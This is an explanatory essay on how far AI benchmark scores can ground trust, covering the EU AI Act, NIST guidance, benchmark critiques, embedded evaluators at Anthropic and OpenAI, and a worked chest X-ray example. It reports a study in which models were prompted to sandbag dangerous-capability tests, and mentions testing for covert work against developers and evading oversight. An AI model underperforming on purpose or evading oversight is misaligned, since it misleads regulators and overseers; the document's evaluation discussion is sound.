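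Publishing a high score can therefore raise trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. But a hospital that turned down a good diagnostic system because all benchmarks have flaws would harm its patients.

### What a hospital, a regulator and a buyer need to know

A company buying a writing assistant mainly needs to know which product does its own tasks best for the price. A ranking is useful for that, and the company can cancel the subscription if it chooses badly. The company also needs to know that the product on sale is the one that was tested. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

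A hospital needs to know what happens to its own patients when its own staff use the system, including which patients the system fails and whether anyone notices in time. Choosing the best available product isn't enough, because even that one might be too dangerous.

Regulators set rules for thousands of users, so they care about rare disasters that a single hospital might not see in ten years. They also need evidence that a company can't easily game, because the company usually knows far more about the system than they do and has a stake in the result.

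The same 85% score could be more than enough for the buyer, far too low for the hospital and almost irrelevant to a regulator worried about misuse.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The supplier must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

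The Act doesn't set a pass mark. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* overstates the text when it describes the Act as requiring high-risk systems to be benchmarked. A supplier must declare an accuracy figure, but the figure could come from a clinical study instead of a public benchmark.

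Other articles set requirements that no accuracy figure could satisfy. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use that output properly. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system. It also covers the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

Benchmarks serve a different purpose in the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the most heavily regulated group, those with "systemic risk", and the Act lists benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a model has such capabilities. It also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

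A company that wants customers would like a high score, but one that wants to avoid extra regulation might prefer a low one. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which researchers prompted models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The study shows that sandbagging is possible, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it to escape regulation. The presumption based on computation also makes sandbagging less useful, since a low score doesn't change how much computation the training took.

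In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. The table compares NIST's list with what benchmarks can measure, which NIST itself doesn't do.

| NIST's characteristic | What a benchmark can measure | What else an institution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy and consistency on the test items | Results in the intended use |
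| Safe | How often a system breaks rules in test cases | How much harm a failure does in this setting |
| Secure and resilient | Resistance to known attacks | People who try to invent new ones |
| Accountable and transparent | Almost nothing | Records, contracts and a person who answers for the system |
| Explainable and interpretable | Whether explanations help people predict a system's answers | Whether the actual users can check an answer |
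| Privacy-enhanced | Whether a model reveals private data that testers know about | Who can see and store the users' data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Differences in errors between groups in the test data | Differences among the people it will affect |

It would be a bad idea to average these into one trust score, because excellent privacy doesn't make up for missing a tumor.

NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 deals more narrowly with automated benchmarks for language models. Under it, testers first decide what they want to learn, then choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. That is a sensible order, which buyers reverse when they start with a published score and then ask what they could use it for. But a hospital can't use guidance on running a benchmark well to decide what score would be good enough.

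### What existing benchmarks leave out

If laws are going to refer to benchmarks, somebody has to check that the benchmarks are good enough for that use. Eriksson and six colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who were not speaking for the Commission, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. They started with well-cited critiques, then checked the works those papers cited and the later works that cited them. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, from poor records of how people made the test data to dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

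In a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with the scripts an outsider would need to replicate the results. Another study of 30 models found that developers had reported the overlap between training data and test items for only nine. Researchers also compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks didn't match those needs, and the most urgently wanted tasks had no benchmarks.

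Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't be the only or even the main source of the assurance policymakers want. They also warn regulators against choosing benchmarks by how often researchers cite them, because a benchmark can become well known just because it was released alongside a popular model. They want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is fit for a particular practical use.

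The review can't show how common any of these faults is. It covers papers that set out to criticize benchmarks, so it would miss sound benchmarks that nobody criticized. It also stops at the end of 2024, before most of the agent tests that companies now cite. Its modest conclusion still holds, because a few serious faults in prominent benchmarks are enough reason for a regulator not to rely on benchmarks alone.

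Even perfect benchmarks would be little use to a regulator if they tested the wrong things. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto a taxonomy of model capabilities for the EU Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate (invent facts) and 31.2% concerned whether performance is reliable, leaving about 7% for everything else. None of the coverage addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most relevant to losing control of AI.

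These shares count questions, so one large set of trivia can swamp several careful tests, and a dozen good tests of self-replication would barely register. A share of zero can't be explained this way, because even one question would raise it above zero. A zero still doesn't mean that nobody tests for these things, since companies and government institutes run private tests, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to find out whether a model would copy itself to another server. But a regulator who wants to know about loss of control has to get the answer from somebody with access to the company.

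### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo tests models for scheming and would like to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still good, because asking a model questions can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal systems.

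On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in it. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to remove some sensitive material.

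METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove other material, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers know that evidence is missing.

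A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, acknowledging that withholding the missing material makes METR's work hard for others to verify but arguing that the material could help other AI developers go faster. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne seems right, because Parliament isn't a rival developer and can't tell how far to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

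Readers who can't see the evidence can still look for signs that an assessor is independent, such as disagreement with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An assessor unwilling to contradict the company would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

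Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed that earlier METR review, though it made no redactions. A veto is a problem even if readers never see the company use it, because they see only the reports it let through and can't tell whether it blocked a worse one.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each assessor's work. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Apollo will check whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz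 thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms for its review of the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's staff will get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the ones that Apollo argues matter most, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

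OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that few can talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, by six people over four months, and stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine.

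For now, an assessor's report is closer to a well-informed second opinion than to an audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An accountant can audit a company's books because people agree on what a profit is, but nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a model would try to escape control.

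These teams' reports could give a hospital some reason to trust a supplier's honesty, but none of the teams is checking whether a model can read an X-ray, so the hospital would have to find that out itself.

### A hospital and an X-ray assistant

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital an assistant that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The figures here are invented. The assistant scored 85% on a public benchmark of 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung. It found 85% of the collapsed lungs and correctly cleared 85% of the other images. The hospital wants to use it in the emergency department to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. A radiologist will still read every image.

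Before testing anything, the hospital writes down which results would lead it to reject the system. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project will be tempted to find every result acceptable.

**Claim 1, that the score is correct.** Chance isn't a big worry, since the margin of error on 1,000 images is about 2 points. The answer key might be wrong, though. Two radiologists relabel 200 of the images without seeing the key, and the hospital measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

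α = 1 − (observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance)

The radiologists disagree on 8 images, or 4%. With half the images positive, chance alone would produce about 50% disagreement, so α is about 0.92. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scoring used to decide whether to deploy a system, and found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no agreement statistic. Agreement doesn't prove that the radiologists are right, so they also check doubtful images against later scans.

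Errors in the benchmark's answer key wouldn't be a reason to reject the assistant, because the hospital could ignore the 85% score and test the assistant on its own images. But the hospital wouldn't buy the assistant if the supplier refused to let it test the exact version being sold.

**Claim 2 is that the score measures how well the assistant detects collapsed lungs.** The hospital removes the images and checks that the assistant can't answer from the doctors' notes alone. It also has to look for shortcuts in the images. Eriksson and colleagues describe a real model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was recognizing chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers excluded the images with drains.

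Suppose 400 of the 500 collapsed lungs in the benchmark have a drain. The assistant could reach its 85% by finding 364 of the 400 with a drain (91%) and only 61 of the 100 without. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so the assistant would be worst at finding the patients the hospital wants it to find. The hospital has set a minimum of 80% for patients without drains, so it would not buy the assistant. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, but the assistant would still miss them too often. If it instead found 85 of the 100, the hospital would continue considering the purchase.

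**Claim 3, that it succeeds every time.** The hospital runs each image five times, then tilts it slightly or changes the brightness, as a busy technician might. The assistant must give the same correct answer every time (pass^k) on nearly all the images. Large collapses can kill quickly, so the hospital requires the assistant to miss fewer than 1% of them. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 different patients with large collapses and no misses, so running 60 patients five times each isn't enough. Few hospitals have 300 suitable cases on file, so this one may have to pool its records with others. If the assistant misses one, the hospital must test more cases before going ahead, and if it keeps missing them, the hospital doesn't buy it.

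**Claim 4 is that people can check the assistant's reasons.** The assistant outlines the area that supposedly led to each flag, and radiologists check whether the outline contains the collapse. The hospital also blanks out the outlined area and, separately, an area of the same size elsewhere. If blanking out the outlined area changes the answer no more often than blanking out the other area, the outline probably doesn't show what the assistant used. The hospital could still buy the assistant and hide the outlines, because a radiologist reads the whole image anyway. If the supplier won't allow the outlines to be hidden, the hospital should not buy it, because an outline in the wrong place could mislead a tired doctor.

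**Claim 5, that the performance carries over.** The assistant now runs silently for 90 days, so that the hospital records its answers but no doctor sees them. In this emergency department only 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung. If the assistant does exactly as well as on the benchmark, 10,000 X-rays will produce these results:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 1,470 |
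| Not flagged | 30 | 8,330 |

Only 170 of the 1,640 flags are right, or about 10%. The assistant is the same, but collapsed lungs are much rarer here than on the benchmark. Its accuracy is still 85%, though a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. The hospital therefore ignores accuracy and will stop using the assistant if it finds fewer than 80% of collapsed lungs or raises more than 20 false alarms a day, compared with about 16 at present.

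A silent run can't show what doctors will do with the flags, and people may do much worse with a good model than the model does alone, as happened in the trials of medical chatbots. So the hospital's last step is a supervised trial, in which it switches the flags on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others.

Suppose X-rays normally wait an average of 60 minutes for a radiologist, and the ones the assistant flags now wait 10. The radiologists aren't reading any faster, so the overall average stays at 60 minutes and unflagged X-rays wait about 70. Patients with a collapsed lung now wait 19 minutes on average (0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 70) instead of 60. But the 15% of them whom the assistant misses wait 10 minutes longer than before, and so do patients with other urgent problems that it wasn't built to find.

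Radiologists may also look less carefully at images the assistant doesn't flag. Say they normally miss 5% of collapsed lungs, and with the assistant they miss 2% of the flagged ones and 15% of the rest. The overall miss rate falls to about 4%, but the risk triples for patients whose collapsed lung the assistant didn't flag, and they are the ones who most need human oversight.

A trial in one hospital would probably miss the difference between overlooking 5% of collapsed lungs and overlooking 4%. With 200 collapsed lungs in each group, that is ten missed cases against eight, which could easily be luck. The trial can show convincingly that waits got shorter, but to detect a change in missed cases, the hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals' or keep counting after the purchase. It should keep counting anyway, and repeat the earlier tests on a private set of images whenever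 the supplier updates the software.

More testing cannot settle whether faster treatment for most of these patients justifies a longer wait for a few. Someone at the hospital has to make that decision and be accountable for it.
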